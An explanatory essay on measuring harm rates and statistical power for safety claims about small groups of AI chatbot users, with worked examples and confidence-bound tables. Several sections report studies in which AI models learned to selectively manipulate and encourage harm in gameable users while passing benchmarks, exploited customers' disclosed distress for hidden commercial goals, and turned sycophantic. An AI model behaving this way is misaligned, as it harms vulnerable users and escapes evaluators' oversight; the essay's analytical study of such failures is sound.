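# Statistical power for safety claims about small groups of AI users

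## Subgroups, harm rates and what a safety claim asserts

A safety claim about an AI chatbot is usually a claim about how often it gives responses that count as harmful. Developers and outside researchers estimate that rate from samples of real conversations or sets of test prompts, and a single figure for all users is the easiest to produce. That figure can be accurate even if the system serves a small group of people badly. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of methods for populations whose members differ, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out that good aggregate results can coexist with poor performance for rare users and less represented languages. Whether a study can detect such a failure, or rule it out, depends largely on how much data comes from the small group. This is a question of statistical power, which is roughly the chance that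 a study reaches the right conclusion when there is one to reach.

### Subgroups and the running example

A *subgroup* is a part of the user population that shares a stated trait or situation, such as people who write in Burmese or people in a suicidal crisis. The same person may be in crisis one week and not the next, so when a subgroup is defined by a temporary situation, it is often more natural to sort conversations than people.

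Bi and colleagues want analysts to state what a group means and how they would assign a new case to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) assigned each user one primary language, the one in which they wrote the largest share of their messages. Under that rule, a person who works in English all day and switches to Burmese for questions about a sick child is an English user. This is reasonable in a study of adoption, but a study of medical safety in Burmese that used the same rule would put some of the most relevant conversations in the wrong group.

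The *group share* is the fraction of all conversations that come from the subgroup. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and found markers of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. If the subgroup consists of the conversations with those markers, its share is about 0.3%. The *harm rate* is the fraction of a group's conversations in which the system's response counts as harmful under a stated rule. If 50 of a group's 1,000 conversations contain such a response, the group's harm rate is 5%.

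In an invented example, one subgroup supplies 0.1% of a service's conversations and has a harm rate of 5%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The subgroup's rate is fifty times the rate for everyone else, but the subgroup is so small that the service's overall rate is only about 0.105%.

On the largest services, 0.1% of users is still a great many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.1% of that is 1.2 million. Some real language communities have about this share. OpenAI's comparison of language growth included every language with at least one million active users, and a language at that threshold has a share of roughly 0.1%. For their own scaling, Sharma and colleagues assume a hypothetical chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day, which they call conservative. On such a service, the invented subgroup would have 100,000 conversations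 a day, 5,000 of them harmful.

### The unit of the count

A harm rate of 5% means little until one knows 5% of what. Suppose that every conversation in the invented subgroup contains ten replies from the system, and that a harmful conversation contains exactly one harmful reply. Then 5% of conversations are harmful but only 0.5% of replies. Suppose also that each user has ten conversations a week and that harm strikes them independently. About 40% of users will then meet at least one harmful reply in a given week. The system behaves identically in all three calculations. (The 40% is probably too high for any real service, since harmful conversations tend to pile up in the same people.)

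In real data, harm rates per user can be much higher than rates per conversation. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a language model score the safety of 15,555 conversations about health. The model rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations high-risk, depending on the country, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users had at least one high-risk conversation. Some of the histories go back to late 2022, and a longer period gives each user more chances to have such a conversation. A rate per user therefore needs a stated period, which is why companies often count by the user-week, meaning one user active in one week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows a similar difference, with possible signs of psychosis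 or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

The right unit depends on the harm. A single reply can do damage if it recommends a dangerous drug dose, but it usually can't create emotional dependence. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that psychological harm may emerge over many exchanges and depends heavily on the individual. An affectionate reply may be benign on its own but harmful as part of a long run, and a rate per message would give it the same weight in both cases.

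A *trial* is one independent observation, and all the usual statistical calculations also assume that the analyst has counted trials correctly. In the running example, a trial is one conversation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes an expert red-teamer (someone who deliberately tries to provoke harmful output) who sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the previous answer. The hundred probes count as one trial because they depend on one another.

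Kaur also analyzes a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That rate bears more directly on deployment, because users receive individual responses.

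### The rule for what counts as harm

The harm rate also depends on how a harmful response is defined. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a seven-point safety scale, gave each conversation the score of its worst reply, and called scores of 3 or below high-risk. They say this cutoff is their own convention. A cutoff of 2 would have lowered the high-risk share from 21–26% of conversations to between 14% and 20%.

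The measured harm rate also depends on what information the judge has about the user. For 5,657 of the conversations, the user's earlier chats had revealed something relevant, such as a chronic illness or a medication, and the two researchers had the same model score the same replies again with that background included. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. In India it went from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations that had passed the first time failed the second, and fitness advice showed the largest rise. A scoring rule that ignores who is asking will therefore tend to miss the failures that are specific to a vulnerable group.

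Other studies use different thresholds for harm. Sharma and colleagues rate conversations on four levels for their potential to distort a user's view of reality. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. Only 0.076% of conversations are rated severe. When they also count moderate cases and the potential to distort a user's value judgments or actions, the rate is about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in software development. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counts a test conversation as "high-intensity harm" only if it has at least five red flags. Even so, the companion apps in that study had rates of 30% to 100%, depending on the user persona and the stage of crisis, with each rate based on ten conversations.

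So a harm rate always depends on more than the model. Kaur makes this point about test procedures in general, noting that a different scoring rule or way of sampling changes the number even when the model stays the same. A harm rate also may not measure harm directly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observed risk scores but no health outcomes, and Akpinar and colleagues don't classify harm but detect behaviours that may lead to it, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious. A harm rate in this sense is the rate of responses that break a rule, and it is much harder to measure how many people end up worse off.

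*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example question that specifies most of these choices. Among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per calendar year does a conversational AI system encourage those thoughts, or fail to discourage them? The question fixes the population, the type of system, the behaviour, the unit and the period, but its answer is a count. To get a harm rate, one would divide that count by the number of conversations in which US users sought such support, which few people outside the companies can estimate.

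### From a sample to a conclusion

A rate estimated from a sample will differ from the true rate by chance alone. A *confidence interval* is a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user's view of reality had become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The 95% means that if someone computed such intervals in many studies whose assumptions hold, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Many readers instead think there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval, a mistake that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If a classifier mislabels conversations, the assumptions fail, and the interval can be narrow yet miss the true rate.

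For safety, the top end of the range matters most. The *upper bound* is the highest harm rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence, normally 95% one-sided, which means the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. In Kaur's example, 520 test prompts produce no harmful responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.57%, a run of 520 prompts would still produce no harmful responses about one time in twenty.

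*Certification* means concluding from data that a harm rate is below a stated limit. After the clean run of 520, a developer could certify that the rate is below 1% but not that it is below 0.5%.

*Power* is the probability that a study reaches a positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. If the limit is 0.6% and the system's true harm rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts can certify the system only if none of the responses are harmful, because a single harmful response raises the upper bound to about 0.9%. The probability of no harmful responses, and therefore the power, is 59%, so a system that deserves certification will fail to get it about two times in five.

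### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a reviewer reads twenty conversations from the subgroup in the running example and finds nothing wrong. If the true harm rate is 5%, this will happen 36% of the time. What can the developer justifiably claim from this result?

"No harm was observed" is true, but it describes only twenty conversations and depends on the person who read them. A hurried reader or a lenient rule can also lead to a finding of no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review drug studies, gives reviewers two questions to ask about such statements: how thorough was the search for adverse effects, and how many patients did the investigators follow, and for how long?

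A claim that the harm rate is below a limit covers all the subgroup's conversations, including those that nobody read. Twenty clean conversations give an upper bound of about 14%. That is enough to certify a limit of 15% but not one much stricter, and a 15% limit offers little assurance for a group in crisis. The claim also requires the twenty conversations to resemble the rest. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not bound harm under a different one unless the analyst can defend some link between the two. Failure to certify is limited evidence too, since a system can fail either because it is dangerous or because it has barely been tested.

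"This group fares no worse than others" is a comparison, and it is a mistake to infer it from a significance test that finds no significant difference between the groups. Greenland and colleagues stress that a nonsignificant result means only that the data would not be unusual if the groups were equal. The same data may also be unsurprising under many other hypotheses. In the running example, zero harmful conversations in twenty does not look worse than everyone else's 0.1%, yet that result would not be unusual given the group's true harm rate, which is fifty times higher than everyone else's.

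Clinical researchers have a better procedure for this, the non-inferiority trial. *Through the looking glass* explains that no finite sample can show that two treatments are exactly equal, so investigators choose a margin, a difference small enough to tolerate. As *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes, they presume that the new treatment is worse than the old by at least the margin, and reject that presumption only if the upper confidence limit for the difference falls below the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the twenty conversations fail this test because they are consistent with a gap of almost fourteen points.

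Even when the true rates are known exactly, the claim about a limit can be true while the comparative claim is false, or the reverse. Under a limit of 6%, both groups in the running example pass, although one has fifty times the harm rate of the other. If both groups had a harm rate of 8%, the subgroup would fare no worse than anyone else, but both would fail. Kaur, who compares models rather than groups of users, adds that detecting a difference is harder, so a test set large enough to bound one harm rate may be far too small to compare two.

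## How an average hides a failing subgroup

The overall harm rate of a service is a weighted average of the harm rates of its groups, and each group's weight is its share of conversations. If the groups don't overlap and together cover every conversation, then

R = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₖhₖ

where R is the overall harm rate, s₁ and h₁ are the share and harm rate of the first group, and so on.

This is where the 0.105% in the running example comes from:

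R = 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.1% = 0.005% + 0.0999% ≈ 0.105%.

If a subgroup accounts for 0.1% of conversations, and 5% of its conversations are harmful compared with 0.1% of everyone else's, the overall harm rate is about 0.105%. That is only about 0.005 percentage points higher than if the subgroup had the same harm rate as everyone else. The difference is so small because it equals the subgroup's share of conversations times the gap in harm rates (0.001 × 4.9 percentage points). Even if every conversation in the subgroup were harmful, the overall rate would still be just under 0.2%.

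A developer who knows the overall harm rate exactly can also use the formula to calculate the highest possible rate for the subgroup. In the worst case, all the harm on the service falls on that group, which gives a harm rate of R/s. In the running example this is 0.105% divided by 0.1%, or 105%, so the average doesn't rule out any harm rate for the group. For a group with a share of 0.3%, about the share of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found markers of severe vulnerability, the same average would allow a harm rate of up to 35%. A low average is reassuring only for much larger groups. A group with a tenth of all conversations could have a harm rate of at most about 1%.

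### What a random sample contains

In practice a developer has only a sample of conversations, which makes the failure even harder to detect. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten from the subgroup. Each conversation in the sample has a one in 20,000 chance of being a harmful one from the subgroup, so the probability that the sample contains no such conversations is (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or 61%. The probability that it contains two or more is 9%.

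The sample will also contain about ten harmful conversations from everyone else. The subgroup's failures raise the expected total from 10 to 10.5, but chance typically moves the total up or down by about three, so nobody could spot the problem from the total. Reading the harmful conversations one by one would not help much either, because only about one in 21 harmful conversations on the whole service comes from the subgroup, and a reader who isn't looking for a pattern will see it as an isolated mistake.

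### Updates that lower the average

An update can reduce the overall harm rate while raising the subgroup's rate. Suppose a new version doubles the subgroup's harm rate but lowers everyone else's from 0.1% to 0.09%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the figures would be as follows.

| | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Harmful conversations a day, before | Harmful conversations a day, after |
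|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 0.1% | 0.09% | 99,900 | 89,910 |
| Subgroup | 5% | 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All users | 0.105% | 0.100% | 104,900 | 99,910 |

Everyone else outnumbers the subgroup by 999 to 1, so a 0.01 percentage point improvement for them can offset a deterioration of almost ten percentage points in the subgroup. The subgroup's rate could have risen to nearly 15% before the overall rate stopped falling.

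Someone who counts every harmful conversation equally could reasonably prefer the new version, since it produces about 5,000 fewer of them a day. Someone who thinks people in a crisis deserve special protection, or that harm to them is more severe, would probably disagree. A developer who looks only at the overall rate will not know about this tradeoff.

The average can also improve when the system has not changed. If half of the subgroup's conversations stopped because those users quit the service, the overall rate would fall from 0.105% to about 0.102%.

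*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports a case in which an average was better but part of it was worse, although the average is over test conditions rather than groups of users. The paper measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by adding a user's opinion to a factual question and recording how much the model's accuracy changes. In one of three conditions the user states the correct answer, so agreeing helps. The net score averages all three conditions, and the harmful score covers only the two in which following the user leads to a mistake. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fine-tuning gave a lower, and so better, net score than prompting alone (3.21 against 4.51) but a higher harmful score (7.61 against 4.41). An auditor who saw only the net score would have concluded that fine-tuning was an improvement.

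### Training on user approval

The subgroup's high harm rate has so far been an assumption, but training on users' approval could produce such a rate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to please simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In the most relevant experiment, it acted as a therapist for users who described problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these examples and repeated the cycle until the ratings levelled off.

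Some of the simulated users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged what they already wanted to do, while the others gave better ratings to sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still treating everyone else appropriately.

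This happened because the training maximized an average. A chatbot loses the gameable users' approval if it gives everyone sound advice, but it can win approval from both kinds of user if it can tell them apart. Average satisfaction then rises partly because of the harm, so more data on average satisfaction would not expose the harm.

The effect did not depend on obvious clues in the users' profiles. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the chatbot learned to rely on a user's favourite colour when that was the only difference between the profiles. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes in that version. 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of its conversations with other users.

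Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models through two public sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the initial model. The prompts were quiz questions, pieces of work to comment on, and unfinished sentences, and none of them resembled a message from a gameable user in therapy. The subgroup's share of the test in the averaging formula was therefore zero, and more prompts of the same kind would not have changed that. A small sample is probably not the main explanation for the unchanged scores, since one of the sycophancy benchmarks used 1,070 questions, each in four versions. The researchers also tried mixing standard safety data into the training, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

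The experiment shows that such targeting can arise, but not how often, and Williams and colleagues make the same distinction. No real people took part, and they argue only that the simulated feedback is plausible for certain minorities of users. Their largest model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2, also became more harmful after training on user feedback, but it is small by today's standards.

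In a later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained a larger set of 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a different training algorithm and three of the original settings. They measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users became than the replies to others. In the therapy setting, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. When the chatbot was a general assistant giving advice on a risky choice, larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of +0.81.

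Further experiments linked this reversal to cues in the prompt. Larger models seemed more careful when the prompt cast them as therapists and called the user vulnerable, but they were also better at noticing a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it. It was hard to predict which models would go wrong. Three of the Qwen models began training with no gap, and one of them ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models in its family. Selective harm therefore doesn't depend on one model or algorithm. However, half of the users in every run were gameable, so the study does not test whether the effect persists when only 2% are.

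*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence, from much newer models tested without further training. It examines what happens when a company gives its customer-service assistant a hidden commercial goal. In one scenario, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommends the refund every time, but with one it cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

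The study's customer messages come in pairs that differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." For each version, the researchers measured how much the hidden goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. Across nine open models, the increase was 10.4 points larger for customers with money trouble than for their matched controls, and 6.7 points larger for customers in distress. Overall, 12 of the 15 models used disclosed distress or financial strain this way.

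The pattern had exceptions. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than their controls, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's preferred option. The study also used simulated customers and didn't measure purchases, only what the assistants wrote.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar reliance on user approval contributed to a real failure in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began a full rollback on April 28. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other changes, and believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

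Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. On aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up rates, preferences between paired responses, and usage patterns, users seemed to like the new version. The company's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used for deployment decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

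The evidence doesn't establish that this was a case of a hidden subgroup. The change in behaviour was broad enough to become obvious within days, and OpenAI published no results by type of user, so outsiders can't tell whether some groups fared worse. The case more directly illustrates a problem with using thumbs-up ratings as a metric. If a person in a manic episode enjoys having a reckless plan praised, their thumbs-up counts in the update's favour.

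A small A/B test would also have included few such people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A subgroup making up 0.1% of users would have had 500,000 members, but a test that gave the new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users would have reached about 100 of those members.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the same problem with a different chatbot. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and a model trained to predict thumbs-ups reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct training target and now uses them only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies.

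Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, a group Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. Some objected that its successor was colder. A group this small can be very satisfied, badly harmed, or both without much effect on any figure for all users.

### Differences between users in recent evaluations

Some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 separate their results by type of user and find large differences. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and personal finance. Another language model rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high vulnerability.

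For users with low vulnerability, ratings made with the profile were about the same as those made without it, or slightly higher. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbots could adapt their answers. This did not fully close the gap between ratings made with and without the profile.

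This problem arises before the scores are averaged. If the judge knows nothing about the users, breaking down its scores by subgroup will not reveal that the same answer is riskier for some of them. The drop in scores is in the same direction as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's result with real users, but its size is less certain. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their judge against human experts, and a profile full of serious problems may lead a judge to mark down almost any answer.

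In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) put 175 prompts about disability to three models, and people with lived experience of disability labelled the 525 responses. Overall, 23.6% of the responses counted as harmful, but the rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. In one example, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

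OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1% of the responses that the annotators labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. A developer who relied on such automated filters would have seen almost no harm in any group, and therefore almost no difference between groups.

The DisaBench figures are not estimates of how often disabled people receive harmful answers, because more than half of the prompts were adversarial. The rate for benign prompts was 13.9%. Prompts differed by type of disability, so a higher rate for vision could partly reflect harder questions, although it appeared in all three models and in nine of the ten applicable harm categories. The labels are also uncertain, because the two annotators assigned to each response disagreed in 27% of cases, which a fifth rater had to decide.

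Language can make a comparable difference. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help carry it out, and recorded how often the models agreed to fetch the page. Four small open models agreed for 61.7% of requests in English and 92.2% in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Across all ten models, the average was 46.9% for English and 67.4% for the six other languages.

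The four closed models in the study fetched pages for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so a general tendency to use tools more in Igbo does not explain the difference. The language of the request mattered more than the language of the page. When the researchers translated only the page, they found no consistent increase in harmful answers.

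In the same study, an average concealed opposite differences between groups of models. After a model had fetched the page, the researchers checked whether its answer was harmful. In the four languages with the least web text, the harm rate averaged over all ten models was only 2.4 points higher than in English, but it was 14.2 points higher in the closed models and 11.6 points lower in the small open ones.

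Even that fall was not a clear gain in safety, because many of the small models' harmless answers were unusable. The models could identify the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in those four languages, depending on the language. They may also misunderstand harmless requests in those languages, such as a request for help with a sick child.

These figures measure how readily a model helps with harmful requests. They don't show how often Igbo speakers are harmed, because the victims could be anyone. Nawal and colleagues point out that weaker safeguards in a language may leave its speakers less protected, but that anyone with a translation tool can exploit the weakness.

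One response to misleading averages is to report the worst cases separately. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used language models to score the responses of 11 systems to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and compared each system's average risk score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts. It reports that systems with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the worst cases. Its model-level scores show a weaker pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have averages of 0.46 and 0.45 and worst-case scores of 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all 11 systems by worst cases instead of averages changes the order of only these two.

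Such a measure is useful when some failures are much more severe than others, but it would not find the subgroup in the running example, because it groups conversations by how harmful they are and not by user. If each conversation is either harmful or not, and fewer than 5% are harmful, the worst 5% will include every harmful conversation on the service, so the harm rate among them is always twenty times the overall rate. In the running example that is 2.1%, which adds no information to the overall rate of 0.105%.

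All of these evaluations measure model outputs, not harm to people. OpenAI's A/B test involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the model, not whether they were better off. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis that reported high rates of sycophantic messages in the chatbot logs of people who suffered psychological harm. We can't calculate a harm rate from such logs, because they leave out everyone who received similar messages and was fine.

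## How many conversations it takes to bound a subgroup's harm rate

Suppose a developer has labelled n conversations from a subgroup and found no harmful ones. If the conversations are independent and the group's true harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

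Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided the series has more than 30 patients. With only twenty conversations, the rule gives 15% instead of the exact 13.9%. Engineers have long used zero-failure tests on mechanical and electrical parts (*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, 2024).

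The same formula gives the sample size for a chosen limit p: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. It takes 59 clean conversations to rule out a harm rate of 5% or more, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

All of these conversations must come from the subgroup. A developer who samples at random from the whole service must divide each figure by the subgroup's share. In the running example, where the share is 0.1%, the three figures become 59,000, about 299,000 and about 3 million. Samples of these sizes contain enough subgroup conversations only on average. A random sample of 299,000 will contain fewer than 299 about half the time, so for a 95% chance of getting enough, the developer would have to draw about 330,000.

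A service with 100 million conversations a day has plenty of data, but a person or classifier has to find the few hundred relevant conversations among hundreds of thousands and judge them correctly. A sample of 1.5 million conversations, the number Sharma and colleagues classified, would contain about 1,500 from the subgroup, enough to bound its harm rate at 1% but not at 0.1%.

### Allowing for some harmful conversations

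Real samples often contain a failure or two. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the zero-failure bound to these cases. If k of n conversations are harmful, the upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one above. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

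To certify a rate below 1%, a developer needs 299 conversations with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The number needed grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the limit, and a developer who kept observing a rate of 0.85% would need about 11,800 conversations. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes the same growth for tests of control policies trained by reinforcement learning, but it uses a 5% limit and 90% confidence, for which 45 runs without a failure are enough.

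The developer has to pick one of these designs before looking at the data. A developer who plans for 299 conversations, finds one harmful, and then extends the sample to 473 gets two chances to pass, so a group with a true harm rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A sequential test designed for such extensions can keep that figure at 5%.

### The chance that a safe group passes

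A test can be large enough to certify a group and still have little power. Suppose the subgroup's true rate is 0.5%, half the limit. The probability that 299 sampled conversations are all harmless is 0.995^299, or 22%, so a developer who runs the smallest possible test will fail to certify the group nearly four times out of five.

Larger tests that tolerate a few failures do better. The table lists designs for a 1% limit. For each design, it gives the number of random conversations required in the running example and the chance of passing at two true rates.

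| Harmful conversations allowed | Subgroup conversations | Random conversations | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 473,000 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 4 | 913 | 913,000 | 52% | more than 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 1,941,000 | 82% | more than 99% |

The smallest test with at least 80% power for a true rate of 0.5% has 1,941 conversations. Increasing the test to 2,000 conversations lowers the power to 79%, because the developer could still allow only 12 harmful conversations and the 59 additional conversations make a thirteenth more likely.

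These numbers depend on the ratio of the true rate to the limit. With a limit of 1%, 80% power requires 473 conversations if the group's true rate is 0.1% and about 14,000 if it is 0.8%. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is half of that, it requires 19,439 conversations from the group, which means sampling about 19 million conversations at random in the running example.

The subgroup in the running example has a true harm rate of 5%, so it should fail the test. It almost certainly will, because the chance that 299 of its conversations would all be harmless is about two in ten million. Detecting a group with a very high harm rate takes far fewer conversations than certifying one with a fairly low rate.

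Published evaluations often neglect power. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same kind of one-sided exact test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Why the usual interval fails

Many evaluations compute confidence intervals from a normal approximation. If p̂ is the observed harm rate, the 95% interval is

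p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no harmful conversations, p̂ is zero and the interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, has zero width. Twenty clean conversations would then appear to prove that the harm rate is exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use this example to argue against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They add that analysts should treat the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately, so a large total does not justify the method. LiveBench, one benchmark they cite, averages 55 questions per task, and 55 clean conversations would still leave an upper bound of 5.3% on the harm rate.

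The problem remains when the sample contains a few harmful conversations. The formula calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few harmful conversations makes both the estimate and the margin too small. Suppose a developer uses the one-sided version of the formula, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, to test 299 conversations against a limit of 1%. One harmful conversation gives an upper bound of 0.88%, so the developer would certify the group after finding either zero or one. A group whose true rate is exactly 1% would pass 20% of the time, four times the intended 5%.

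More data doesn't always make the usual 95% interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because, at 592 observations, the interval for a sample with exactly one failure ends just below 0.5% and so no longer contains the true rate. About 15% of samples of this size have exactly one failure.

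Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual interval is bad, but neither paper recommends Clopper–Pearson as the first choice. Bowyer and colleagues find it too wide on average and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which computes the margin of error from the hypothesized rate instead of the observed one. That is sensible advice for estimating accuracy, but I expect a regulator certifying a system to care more about the guarantee. A one-sided Wilson bound certifies a 1% limit after only 268 clean conversations, and a group with a harm rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time. Clopper–Pearson never lets that error rate exceed 5%, and here it requires 31 more conversations.

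### What a clean result proves

The 5% in a certification test is the chance that a group at the limit would pass. It is not the chance that a group that has passed is unsafe, which also depends on how likely a safe group was to pass. Kaur captures this with a likelihood ratio. She sets up two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, and divides the probability of a clean result under the first by its probability under the second:

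Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ near 1 means the clean result was about equally likely under either rate, so it provides almost no evidence. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

The probability of seeing 299 clean conversations in a row is about 0.050 if the harm rate is 1% and 0.223 if it is 0.5%, so Λ is about 0.22. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the 1% rate a probability of about 18% after it.

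Kaur uses the formula to calculate how many clean trials support each claim. The columns show the elevated rate, and the acceptable rate is always half that.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A group at the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
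| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

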